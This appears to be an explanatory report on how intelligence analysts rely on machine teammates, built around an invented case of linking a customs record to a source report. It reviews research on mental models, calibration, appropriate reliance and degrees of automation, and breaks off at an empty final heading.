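# How analysts react to different levels of machine cognition, and when machines should explain themselves

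## Analysts, machine teammates and the question of explanation

Analysts in intelligence agencies, police forces and cyber defence draw conclusions from incomplete and conflicting information, and defend those conclusions to a decision maker. Software has searched and sorted material for them for decades, and newer systems also infer, recommend and draft. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have studied how people respond to these systems, and what machines should explain about their output and when.

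In an invented case that illustrates most of the terms, an analyst follows one country's attempts to buy equipment for enriching uranium, and has an assessment due this afternoon. She is reading a customs record which shows that a small trading firm has imported vacuum pumps. Beside it, the machine that searches her agency's files displays a four-month-old report from a human source about an engineer who has rented a warehouse. A line on her screen joins the two documents, with a match score of 0.87. If the firm's director and the engineer are the same man, the routine customs record may be the first sign of a secret workshop, but if they only have similar names, she is about to send an official after an innocent importer.

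### Work that is hard to score

In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision makers rely on others to observe and interpret because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or look at its missiles themselves. When an analyst uses a link found by a machine, she has in turn delegated some of the searching and matching, but she still answers for the result.

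It is hard to tell whether she answers well. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguishes puzzles, which new information can settle and whose answers somebody can check, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and may have no knowable answer yet. The question of where the pumps went is a puzzle, while the question of what the country's leaders would do with a workshop is closer to a mystery. The laboratory's staff had tried structured experiments on AI support for analysts, measuring factors such as speed, correctness, speech, heart rate and reported workload, but found the experiments less helpful than they had hoped. Few military staff were free to take part, and nobody could observe what would have happened after a different decision.

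The rarity of real links adds to the difficulty. If a machine checks 100,000 pairs of reports, of which only ten belong together, and it finds nine of those ten but wrongly links 1 per cent of the rest, it will display about 1,009 links. Only nine will be real, so the positive predictive value, the share of displayed links that are real, is below 1 per cent. An analyst therefore can't conclude much from a high score on one link without some idea of how often links with that score are false.

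The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for the US intelligence agencies, raises the same worry. It suggests that if two valuable clues appeared in a list of 100 spurious connections, analysts might well disregard them. Laboratory work on mammograms and baggage screening has also found that people are more likely to miss a rare target than a common one, and quicker to give up looking for it. The survey extends this finding to analysts.

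Answers to some questions can be scored. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research-funding body, forecasters gave probabilities for events with a deadline, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 October 2011. Researchers then computed a Brier score for each question by taking the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0) for each possible outcome and adding these together. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to something that then happened scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, where zero is perfect. The method needs a precise question and a closing date, and the warehouse case has neither.

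Written analysis can be judged years later, often on its method. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the CIA's director ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised in February 2026, after a review that reached back a decade. The president's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified the products, and an internal CIA review agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence. An assessment can meet those standards and still turn out wrong. Routine grading is also open to dispute. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has a scale for rating products. In *the odni rating scale issues abound*, van Gelder (2019) asked whether that scale is reliable and valid, and how to compute an overall score from it.

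### From tool to teammate

The machine in the example retrieved a document that the analyst had not asked for. *Human-Machine Teaming*, an October 2019 leaflet from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US research laboratory, places the difference between a tool and a teammate at about that point. The user of a tool directs each task or watches closely to make sure the tool performs it properly. A teammate has enough autonomy to get on with the job, stays connected with the people it works with, learns from them, and offers suggestions and backup. A *machine teammate* is therefore a system that acts partly on its own initiative towards a goal it shares with the analyst.

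The laboratory's planned machine teammate for analysts is a "machine analytic assistant", which would rely heavily on a visual language. Its researchers describe a machine teammate along two high-level dimensions, common ground and autonomy. With common ground, the machine would have a record that the analyst is looking for enrichment equipment this week, not tax fraud, and she would understand what the line on the screen stands for. Autonomy is how much the machine does without instruction, such as discarding weak links before she sees them or opening a new search on the engineer overnight. The researchers' diagram also includes attention management, mutual predictability, cost control, a shared mental model, goal negotiation and agency. They label the relationships in it as hypothesised.

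Both dimensions make sense, because a machine with a lot of autonomy and little common ground would produce well-made links to the wrong question. But the scheme is a design idea, not a result. The closest thing to evidence in the leaflet comes from a related project, Escape Routes, which shows users why an image classifier grouped some pictures together and rejected others. PNNL reports that person and machine together were more accurate than either alone, but it gives no figures and doesn't say who took part. It also says that its machines can provide explanations "when needed", but doesn't say when that is.

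A machine is a "teammate" only in a limited sense. As in a human team, analyst and machine need some way to coordinate, and the analyst needs to predict what the machine will do and notice when it has gone wrong. But unlike a human colleague, who has interests of her own and can break a promise, software has no stake in the outcome.

### What agencies have in use

In 2019 the National Academies committee thought that autonomous systems fit for intelligence analysis might not exist yet. Agencies have since moved a good way towards them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, from June 2026, lists several systems:

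- Project Maven applies computer vision to military imagery.
- The National Security Agency's Human Language Technology program identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts.
- The CIA's OSIRIS uses large language models to summarise open-source material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot.

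*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) mentions that the FBI uses AI to help identify and prioritise tips.

The CIA has gone furthest in public. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report written without human involvement. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), he expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, adds that the CIA tested 300 AI projects over the preceding year, that the assistants will help draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, and that people will still make the important decisions. The 2019 survey cited nearly 140 CIA projects under way in 2017, which is not directly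 comparable with the number tested.

Journalists got nearly all of this from current or former officials. It is decent evidence of what the agencies have and want, but not of how accurate the systems are or how analysts treat their output.

### Belief, attitude and action

The analyst's *mental model* of the machine is what she believes about how it joins documents and when it will succeed or fail. Suppose the machine compares names by spelling and adds weight for a shared freight company. It will do well with names that every clerk spells the same way and badly with names that clerks have transliterated differently. The line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong is its *error boundary*. Her mental model is useful to the extent that it puts this boundary in roughly the right place, which researchers can test by asking her to predict when the machine will succeed or fail.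 She may learn to check every transliterated name without understanding the matching algorithm.

*Trust* is the analyst's attitude towards the machine, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on the machine's output, which an observer can see. An analyst can trust the machine without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. She may rate it highly but leave the link out because she has no time to verify it, while a sceptical colleague includes it because the deadline is close. Using the link when the director and the engineer are different men is *overreliance*, and dropping it when they are the same man is *underreliance*. At the time, overreliance may look like efficiency and underreliance like prudence. Recognising either requires knowing whether the two men are the same, and in this line of work analysts may never find out. *Calibration* is the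 match between how often she expects the machine to be right and how often it is. An analyst who expected nine links in ten to be correct in a month like the one above would be very badly calibrated.

*Transparency* means information about the machine's state, aims and limits that is available while it works, such as a notice that the index stops at last month's reports or a warning about transliterated names. An *explanation* covers why the machine produced a particular output or behaves as it does. For example, it joined these two documents because the surnames are similar and the same freight company appears in both. If nearly all of the 0.87 score came from the freight company, which 400 other firms use, but the screen displays the surname most prominently, the explanation is plausible but misleading. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

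### What "level of machine cognition" can mean

The *level of machine cognition* is how much perceiving, inferring, deciding and learning a system does, or appears to do. It has no standard scale. The National Academies committee borrowed a scheme that sorts tasks by whether they call for skill, rules, knowledge or expertise, and assigns more of the work to people as uncertainty rises. PNNL uses common ground and autonomy. Neither scheme produces a number that readers could use to compare the "more intelligent" machines in different studies.

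Experimenters vary two things. One is the *degree of automation*, meaning how many stages of a task the machine performs and how much of each. The machine might only return both documents when the analyst searches for the surname. It might also link them without being asked, conclude that one man is behind both, recommend that she alert the official, or write the paragraph.

Machines also differ in how sophisticated they seem. The same link, with the same score and accuracy, could come from something called a matching script or from a named assistant that writes fluent prose in the first person. An experimenter who compares a keyword search with a chatty assistant that also drafts text changes both the work the machine does and how sophisticated it seems, and so cannot tell which change affected the participants.

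Outside the laboratory, too, how an AI system appears can differ from how it performs. Analysts who worked alongside some AI systems told Dstl that it felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". Dstl's staff also warn that a system can sound human without doing what it seems to be doing. They gathered these impressions from conversation and observation, so the impressions still need to be tested in experiments.

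### What a machine-assisted judgement has to meet

A US intelligence analyst must write up a link under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), however the link was found. The directive grew out of a law Congress passed in 2004, after the faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The U.S. Intelligence Community's public summary dates the standards to 2007 and their latest approval to June 2023. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine tradecraft standards. The directive does not cover purely law-enforcement information, so a police analyst may follow different rules.

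| Tradecraft standard | What it would mean for the vacuum pumps |
|---|---|
| Sources, data and methods | Describe how good the customs record, the source report and the matching method are |
| Uncertainty | Give a likelihood, and the reasons for doubt |
| Information, assumptions and judgements | Keep "the same freight company appears in both" apart from "they are the same man" |
| Alternatives | Assess the possibility of two unrelated men |
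| Relevance | Explain what the finding implies for the official |
| Argument | Put the main message first, and admit contrary evidence |
| Change or consistency | Say whether this departs from earlier published judgements |
| Accuracy | Make the best judgement that the information allows, without ducking a hard one |
| Visual information | Use a map or chart where it is clearer than text |

The directive's standard on uncertainty is easy to misapply to match scores. It defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95. Translating a score of 0.87 as "very likely" is correct only if about 87 in every 100 pairs with that score really match, which many scoring methods don't guarantee. A single number on a screen also blurs likelihood and confidence, which analysts must state in separate sentences because likelihood concerns the event and confidence concerns the basis for the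 judgement.

McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, worked out what a generative tool would have to do under two of the nine standards, those on separating information from judgement and on alternatives. It would have to cite the original documents, so that the analyst could recreate the finding, and mark which words it took directly from them. It would also have to report facts without interpreting them. His example is a surveillance report in which a driver runs red lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the roadside; saying that he drove "evasively" is already an interpretation. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise any analysis it had based on the first report. It would also have to explain why each alternative interpretation was less persuasive.

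McMahon derived these requirements from the directive and reports no test of a tool against them. They are still demanding, since a bare score of 0.87 would fail the first. But a fluent explanation that misrepresents how the tool made the match might pass unnoticed, which is presumably why he also wants tools to meet the US standards institute's principle that an explanation correctly reflect the process behind the output.

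The directive does not explicitly mention technology. McMahon thinks its reference to "methodologies" could cover AI, though an analyst may not know that a machine helped produce the material she receives. He proposed a clause requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, a May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues more broadly that the standards suit a time when information was scarce and secret and the long written report was the main product. In August 2026, ODNI was still working on a policy blueprint and standards for AI adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*. Ellis has said that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what the machines produce.

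### What the 2019 survey asked

A tool could meet all of McMahon's requirements and still present its link at a bad time. The National Academies committee asked whether AI should offer its information before, during or after the analyst's initial decision, and expected different rules to produce different outcomes. If the link appears before she has read the customs record, she may read the record as evidence of a secret workshop. If it appears halfway through, it interrupts her. Drawing on studies of other workplaces, the committee noted that interruptions do the most harm when the task is complex and they don't come at a natural stopping point. If the link appears after she has made up her mind, she can compare it with her own independent view, but she may also have a reason to defend that view.

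The committee also asked how many links a machine should show an analyst. Showing only the strongest may hide the one that matters, while showing everything leaves the analyst to sort through them. It also asked whether the machine should loosen its threshold if the analyst keeps marking its suggestions as uninteresting. The committee saw no straightforward answers to these questions. It did not think flagging a connection was enough, and wrote that it would be useful if machines could explain how they reached their findings.

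Other questions were how to divide tasks between people and machines, how an AI agent affects the human team members' trust, skill and awareness of the situation, and how much control the analyst should keep. Research on control in aircraft navigation and production facilities consistently supported keeping a person active when a system reaches a decision or chooses an action. It also associated overreliance on automated analysis with more failures and a poorer grasp of the situation. However, pilots and plant operators usually find out soon whether the machine was right, and the committee left open whether analysts would make the same errors, or make them in the same way.

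## How to measure whether an analyst understands the machine

For an analyst with a deadline, understanding the machine mostly means knowing which of its outputs to use. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into something researchers can test. In its setup, the machine recommends an answer for each case, and a person accepts or overrides it, then sees how well she did before the next case.

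For each case x, the machine gives an answer h(x). The error boundary is a function f that is "true" where h(x) is correct and "false" where it is wrong. The analyst's mental model of the machine's reliability is another function, m, which assigns "trust" or "do not trust" to each case. She understands the machine to the extent that m and f agree. She will tend to overrely on the machine where m is "trust" and f is "false", and to underrely on it where m is "do not trust" and f is "true".

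The function m can depend only on what the analyst can see. In the vacuum pump case, she sees a surname and a freight company, while the machine may also compare phone numbers that her screen doesn't display. Two links could then look identical to her even though one is right and the other wrong, so the machine's errors would seem random. The person can also know something the machine doesn't. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient doesn't take his medicine, a fact missing from the electronic record.

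The error boundary also differs from the decision boundary, which separates the cases the machine labels "match" from those it labels "no match". An analyst may know exactly what makes the machine link two reports without knowing which links are wrong.

### Two analysts with equal trust

In this illustrative example, a machine is right on 80 of 100 cases, and an analyst working alone is right on 70 per cent of any set of cases. Analyst A trusts 72 of the machine's 80 right outputs and 6 of its 20 wrong ones. She works out the other 22 cases herself, so she scores 72 + 0.7 × 22 = 87.4. Analyst B also trusts 78 outputs, but she picks them at random. On average 80 per cent of them, or 62.4, are right. Her own work on the other 22 cases adds 15.4, for a total of 77.8.

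| | Right outputs trusted | Wrong outputs trusted | Right answers from own work | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 72 | 6 | 15.4 | 87.4 |
| Analyst B | 62.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 77.8 |
| Someone who trusts every output | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Someone who knows the error boundary exactly | 80 | 0 | 14 | 94 |

Counting trusted outputs would show no difference between A and B, although A gets almost ten more cases right. B would do better by accepting every output.

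The example assumes that an analyst is as accurate on the cases she takes over as on any others. If the same badly scanned reports are hard for both A and the machine, A gains less from understanding the machine. She would still score above 80 if she got more than 8 of her 22 cases right, because the machine would have got 8 of them right.

### Which error boundaries people can learn

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition of their experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers played a game with an AI system named Marvin, which labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. A worker who accepted a label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. She could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so workers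 could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues on the same game, Marvin began with 80 per cent accuracy. Accepting every label would then have earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.

Workers did learn, though not always directly. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She learned to override Marvin on small red circles after one cost her money, then lost more on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45. Her early mental model was too narrow, but a worker's model can also be too broad, for example if the worker distrusts Marvin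 on all small shapes.

Workers learned simple boundaries more easily. They scored higher when Marvin erred on objects that fitted one description, such as "red and square", than when it erred on objects that fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because workers had more possible patterns to consider. But with the number of visible features held constant, scores rose when a single description included more of them. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

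Consistency mattered as well. The researchers varied how often Marvin erred on objects that fitted the description and on those that didn't:

| Error rate on objects that fit | Error rate on all other objects | Share of workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% |

The last row probably overstates how badly people learn a fuzzy boundary. Outside the description, accepting a label earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions, so even a worker who understood the pattern perfectly had little reason to act on it. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam. This may have removed some honest workers who never found the boundary, so the results may overstate how well people did.

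The experiments still support the conclusion that one machine can be more useful than another with the same accuracy. If a document matcher fails almost only on transliterated names, an analyst can learn when not to rely on it. She could learn very little if its errors were scattered. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when errors follow no pattern at all, she should always follow the machine if it does better than she does on average, and never if it does worse.

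Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for predictable errors. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from tasks with coloured shapes and immediate feedback, and a software update can change when the system errs after people have learned the pattern. Researchers have added little since. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper, reports that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

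### Asking for predictions

The most direct way to test an analyst's mental model of the machine is to have her predict its output. A researcher can show her a new pair of reports, ask whether the machine will link them, then reveal the output and repeat with other pairs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes this kind of task as promising for studying mental models, particularly when combined with interviews afterwards.

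The matcher described earlier checks 100,000 pairs and displays about 1,009 links, so an analyst who always predicts "no link" will be right on 99 per cent of the pairs. A test therefore needs a fair number of both outcomes, and some cases where a sensible person could expect either. Even then, a high score shows only that the analyst can predict what the machine will do. She might correctly predict that it will link two men with similar names, and wrongly believe that they are the same man.

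To test whether the analyst knows the error boundary, the researcher also shows her the output and asks whether it is correct. The researcher then compares her answers, the function m, with f. It is best to report the results for right and wrong outputs separately, because if 80 of 100 outputs are right, someone who calls them all correct would score 80 per cent overall without spotting an error. Analyst A recognises 90 per cent of the right outputs (72 of 80) and 70 per cent of the wrong ones (14 of 20).

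Researchers sometimes infer these predictions from people's behaviour, as in the Marvin game, but behaviour also depends on the stakes. With a gain of 4 cents and a loss of 16, a worker should accept a label only if she is more than 80 per cent sure of it. If she is 75 per cent sure, she should press "compute" even though she thinks Marvin is probably right. Similarly, an analyst who checks a link before sending it to a minister may still think it is probably correct.

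### Interviews, diagrams and probabilities

An analyst's predictions show whether her mental model of the machine works on the test cases, but not what that model contains. Two analysts might both distrust the links to a set of Iranian names, one because she thinks the machine handles transliteration badly and the other because she thinks it lacks Iranian records. They would disagree about a transliterated Russian name. In an interview, a researcher can ask each analyst why she expects an error and what change to the case would make her expect a correct answer. The researcher can also ask them to draw the documents, features and steps that lead to a link, and compare the drawings with the machine's design.

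*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* concludes that people need to analyse an AI agent's behaviour as well as understand its technology. In its large online study, people played a game with an agent and then answered a survey about it. Those who won more often had better estimates of the agent's abilities. The correlation doesn't show whether better estimates led to more wins, or whether winning players simply saw more of what the agent could do.

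Interviews are also hard to score, and they may change what they are meant to measure. Mueller and colleagues warn that experimental procedures tacitly leave participants to explain the system to themselves. An analyst who has to describe the matcher aloud may work out something she would never have considered at her desk. Measuring how well a person and a machine share a view of their task and team is harder still. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, found it unclear how researchers should quantify such shared models.

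To measure calibration, the researcher asks the analyst for the probability that each output is correct, groups the outputs by that probability, and checks how often the machine was right in each group. But good calibration doesn't require much understanding. Suppose Analyst B knows that the machine is right on 80 per cent of cases and gives that figure every time. She is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good output from a bad one. Analyst A gives 92 per cent to the 78 outputs she trusts, of which 72 are right, and 36 per cent to the other 22, of which 8 are right. She is also well calibrated, but her probabilities are far more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference, with B scoring 0.32 and A about 0.21. A study of analysts should therefore report such a score alongside calibration.

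### Switching after advice

In many experiments, participants answer a question, receive the machine's advice, and answer again, so researchers can observe what the advice changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this method.

The simplest measures show how much people follow the machine. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the machine's. The switch fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the machine's answer. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 after advice of 60 has moved halfway to the advice, which is a weight of one half. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible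 AI* (2025) notes that the switch fraction and the weight of advice describe how people rely on AI, but that it is harder to measure whether they rely on it appropriately. For example, a person who switches to every piece of wrong advice has a high switch fraction.

Schemmer and colleagues took correctness into account. They kept only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right, which leaves four possible outcomes:

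| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch to the machine's answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal of the machine's answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

They then calculated two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of correct switches divided by the number of cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
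- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of correct refusals divided by the number of cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

Both ratios are necessary because someone who always switches has an RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero, while someone who never switches has the reverse.

The first answer is necessary too, because without it a researcher can't distinguish an analyst whom the machine misled from one who would have made the same mistake alone. The older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts both as overreliance. But both ratios leave out cases where the analyst's first answer matches the machine's. If an analyst already suspects the wrong man and the machine agrees, she may become more certain and stop looking for alternatives. This may be one of the more dangerous effects a machine can have on an assessment.

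Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios on 200 people recruited through the website Prolific, one of whom they excluded from the analysis. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The classifier that advised them was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the classifier's verdicts, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced each verdict.

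| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Average trust, on a seven-point scale | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The difference in RAIR was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the difference in RSR was not significant. A review is either genuine or fake, so the verdict-only group's RSR of 71.87 per cent means that people switched to wrong advice 28.13 per cent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (29.59 per cent). They seem to have been reluctant to switch at all and hardly able to tell when they should. It is therefore doubtful that they could recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that they could. The group with highlighted words switched to right advice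 38.87 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 30.55 per cent of the time, so those participants could apparently discriminate a little.

Estimating the ratios also takes many cases. If the analyst and machine in the illustrative example make their mistakes independently, 100 cases will include only 24 where she is wrong and the machine is right, and 14 where she is right and the machine is wrong. With a machine that is right 99 times in 100, fewer than one case in 100 would test whether she can refuse bad advice. Researchers can add more errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but then participants face a much worse machine than the one they would use at work.

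### Why trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they trust a machine is much easier. Schemmer and colleagues measured trust with four statements, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Someone could agree with that and have no idea when the classifier fails. In their experiment, the two groups gave nearly identical trust ratings, although their RAIR differed by nine percentage points. Analysts A and B might also give the same rating, because such a questionnaire measures one attitude to the whole machine, while the error boundary concerns individual cases.

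Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may express high trust in a machine because it usually agrees with her, including when both are wrong. Ratings of confidence, usefulness or understanding have a similar weakness, because people are assessing themselves. Ratings can still help explain behaviour. If an analyst never opens a tool, her activity log won't show whether she distrusts it or has never heard of it.

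Satisfaction with an explanation is no better a measure of understanding. An analyst may like an explanation because it is short and fluent, or because it supports what she already thought, but none of these qualities makes it faithful or helps her predict the next error. Bansal and colleagues observe that an explanation can describe how a system works without disclosing when it will fail. To test whether an explanation improves analysts' mental models, a researcher should give it to only some analysts, then ask all of them to predict errors on new cases.

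Few researchers have used the behavioural measures with people who have relevant expertise. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. The measures are sound in principle, but the typical scores in these studies are a poor guide to how an intelligence analyst would score.

### When nobody knows the answer

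Most of these measures require someone to know the correct answer, which is often impossible in intelligence work. Some work better than others when the answer is unknown.

| Measure | What remains without a known answer |
|---|---|
| Predicting the machine's next output | All of it, because the researcher only needs the output |
| Predicting its errors | The predictions, but nobody can mark them |
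| Interviews and diagrams | A comparison with the machine's design, but not with its error boundary |
| Calibration | The analyst's probabilities, but no success rate to compare them with |
| Agreement and switch fractions | The counts, but not whether following the machine was wise |
| RAIR and RSR | Nothing, because both depend on which answers were right |

A panel of senior analysts could supply the missing answers, but the researcher would then be measuring agreement with the panel. If the panel and the machine shared a mistaken assumption, an analyst who correctly rejected the machine's output would appear to rely on it too little.

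Closed cases are a better source of test questions. An agency could take old reports about people whose identities it later confirmed, and ask analysts to predict where the machine would link them wrongly. It could also break a live question into parts and test analysts on the parts somebody can check, such as whether the importer and the engineer are the same man. Either method would measure how well analysts understand the machine only on answerable questions, and the machine's errors on other questions could follow a different pattern. Closed cases may also be easier than average, because enough evidence eventually turned up to settle them.

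The error boundary is hard to define for some questions. If a machine gives a 60 per cent chance that the leaders will authorise enrichment and they don't, its answer wasn't necessarily wrong. Researchers can judge such forecasts over many comparable questions, but they can't label each one "true" or "false", as Bansal and colleagues' definition requires.

Analysts also lose the feedback they would learn from. Marvin's errors cost the workers money within seconds, which taught them where the boundary was. An analyst who sends off her assessment and never hears what happened to the importer can use the same matcher for years without learning which of its links to distrust.

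## How people respond as the machine does more of the work

An analyst who compares documents herself gets some practice at spotting a bad match, even if nobody tells her the right answer. When a machine compares them for her, she gets less practice and has less reason to open the documents. Human factors researchers have studied this problem for more than forty years, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms or simplified laboratory versions of them.

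### Four stages of a task

Much of their work uses the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The scheme divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting, and a machine can do more or less of each.

| Stage | Analytic work | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|
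| Gathering information | Collecting reports | Returns the reports that contain a surname the analyst typed | Decides which reports she sees |
| Analysing it | Linking reports | Puts the customs record and the source report side by side | Concludes that the importer and the engineer are the same man |
| Choosing | Ranking hypotheses | Lists possible explanations | Settles on a secret workshop |
| Acting | Drafting and sending a judgement | Fills in the source references | Writes the assessment and sends it to the official |

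The degree of automation rises as a machine does more within a stage or covers later stages, but some machines can't be ranked this way. Suppose one tool discards 99 per cent of reports before the analyst sees them but gives no further help, while another shows her every report and recommends a conclusion. Ranking the two would require deciding how much weight to give automated gathering relative to an automated recommendation.

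Analysing and choosing are also harder to tell apart in an analyst's work than in a doctor's. A doctor makes a diagnosis and then picks a treatment, whereas an analyst mostly delivers a diagnosis. Ranking hypotheses is therefore part of the analysis if the official is the one who acts, but it is a choice if delivering the assessment counts as the analyst's action.

In 2019, the National Academies committee sketched a future system for analysts in which the machine would work at every stage. It would learn from analysts' search habits, alert two analysts when their searches overlap, look for evidence for and against the hypotheses analysts rate highest, and draft the report. But the analyst would pick the working hypothesis before the machine began drafting.

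### Routine work and breakdowns

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis of what happens as the degree of automation rises. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees. Few of these reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They treated two results as tied unless they differed significantly.

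They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the results always rise with the degree of automation and −1 if they always fall. For example, an experiment might compare three machines and find that the most automated one produces a better result than the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs are then in the expected order and one is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
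|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance on a second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the task and the machine, and what is likely to happen next. The researchers measured it partly by asking participants questions and partly by looking at their mistakes, such as following wrong advice without noticing it was wrong.

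So people with more automation tended to do better while it worked, and worse when it stopped and they had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. But tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, so a small but significant gain counts as much as a huge one.

The results for workload and awareness are weaker than those for performance. More automation reduced workload in six experiments, increased it in two and made no difference in four. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, but the workload result still narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

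The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared machines that only help people understand a situation with machines that also choose an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis's own team ran both. The −0.90 average is therefore a good reason to suspect that something changes when a machine starts choosing actions, but it doesn't establish that.

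### Why more automation might make failures worse

Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay more aware of a situation when they choose the action themselves. They draw on the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. An analyst who ranks the hypotheses has to compare each one with the reports, and will probably remember that the surname match was weak. If she only approves the machine's ranking, she may not notice the weak match, and she has to start the comparison from scratch when the machine's index turns out to be missing last week's reports.

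Another, simpler explanation is that people check a reliable machine less often, so they are less likely to be looking when it fails. On this account, the analyst could understand the case well and still miss the error because she was working on something else.

The evidence that lost awareness causes poor performance after a breakdown is mixed. Two experiments with a particularly strong trade-off between routine and breakdown performance also found clear losses of awareness. But in another experiment, performance after a breakdown fell consistently as automation rose, with no measurable change in awareness. Either the measure failed to detect a loss of awareness, or people can do badly after a breakdown for other reasons, such as being out of practice.

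The two explanations call for different remedies. If lost awareness is the problem, showing people what the machine is doing might help, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a review of 15 studies that supports this. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and acting wherever failures would be serious. They doubt the common advice to use a medium degree of automation, because they found no degree below which automation had benefits without drawbacks.

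### Do trained professionals react the same way?

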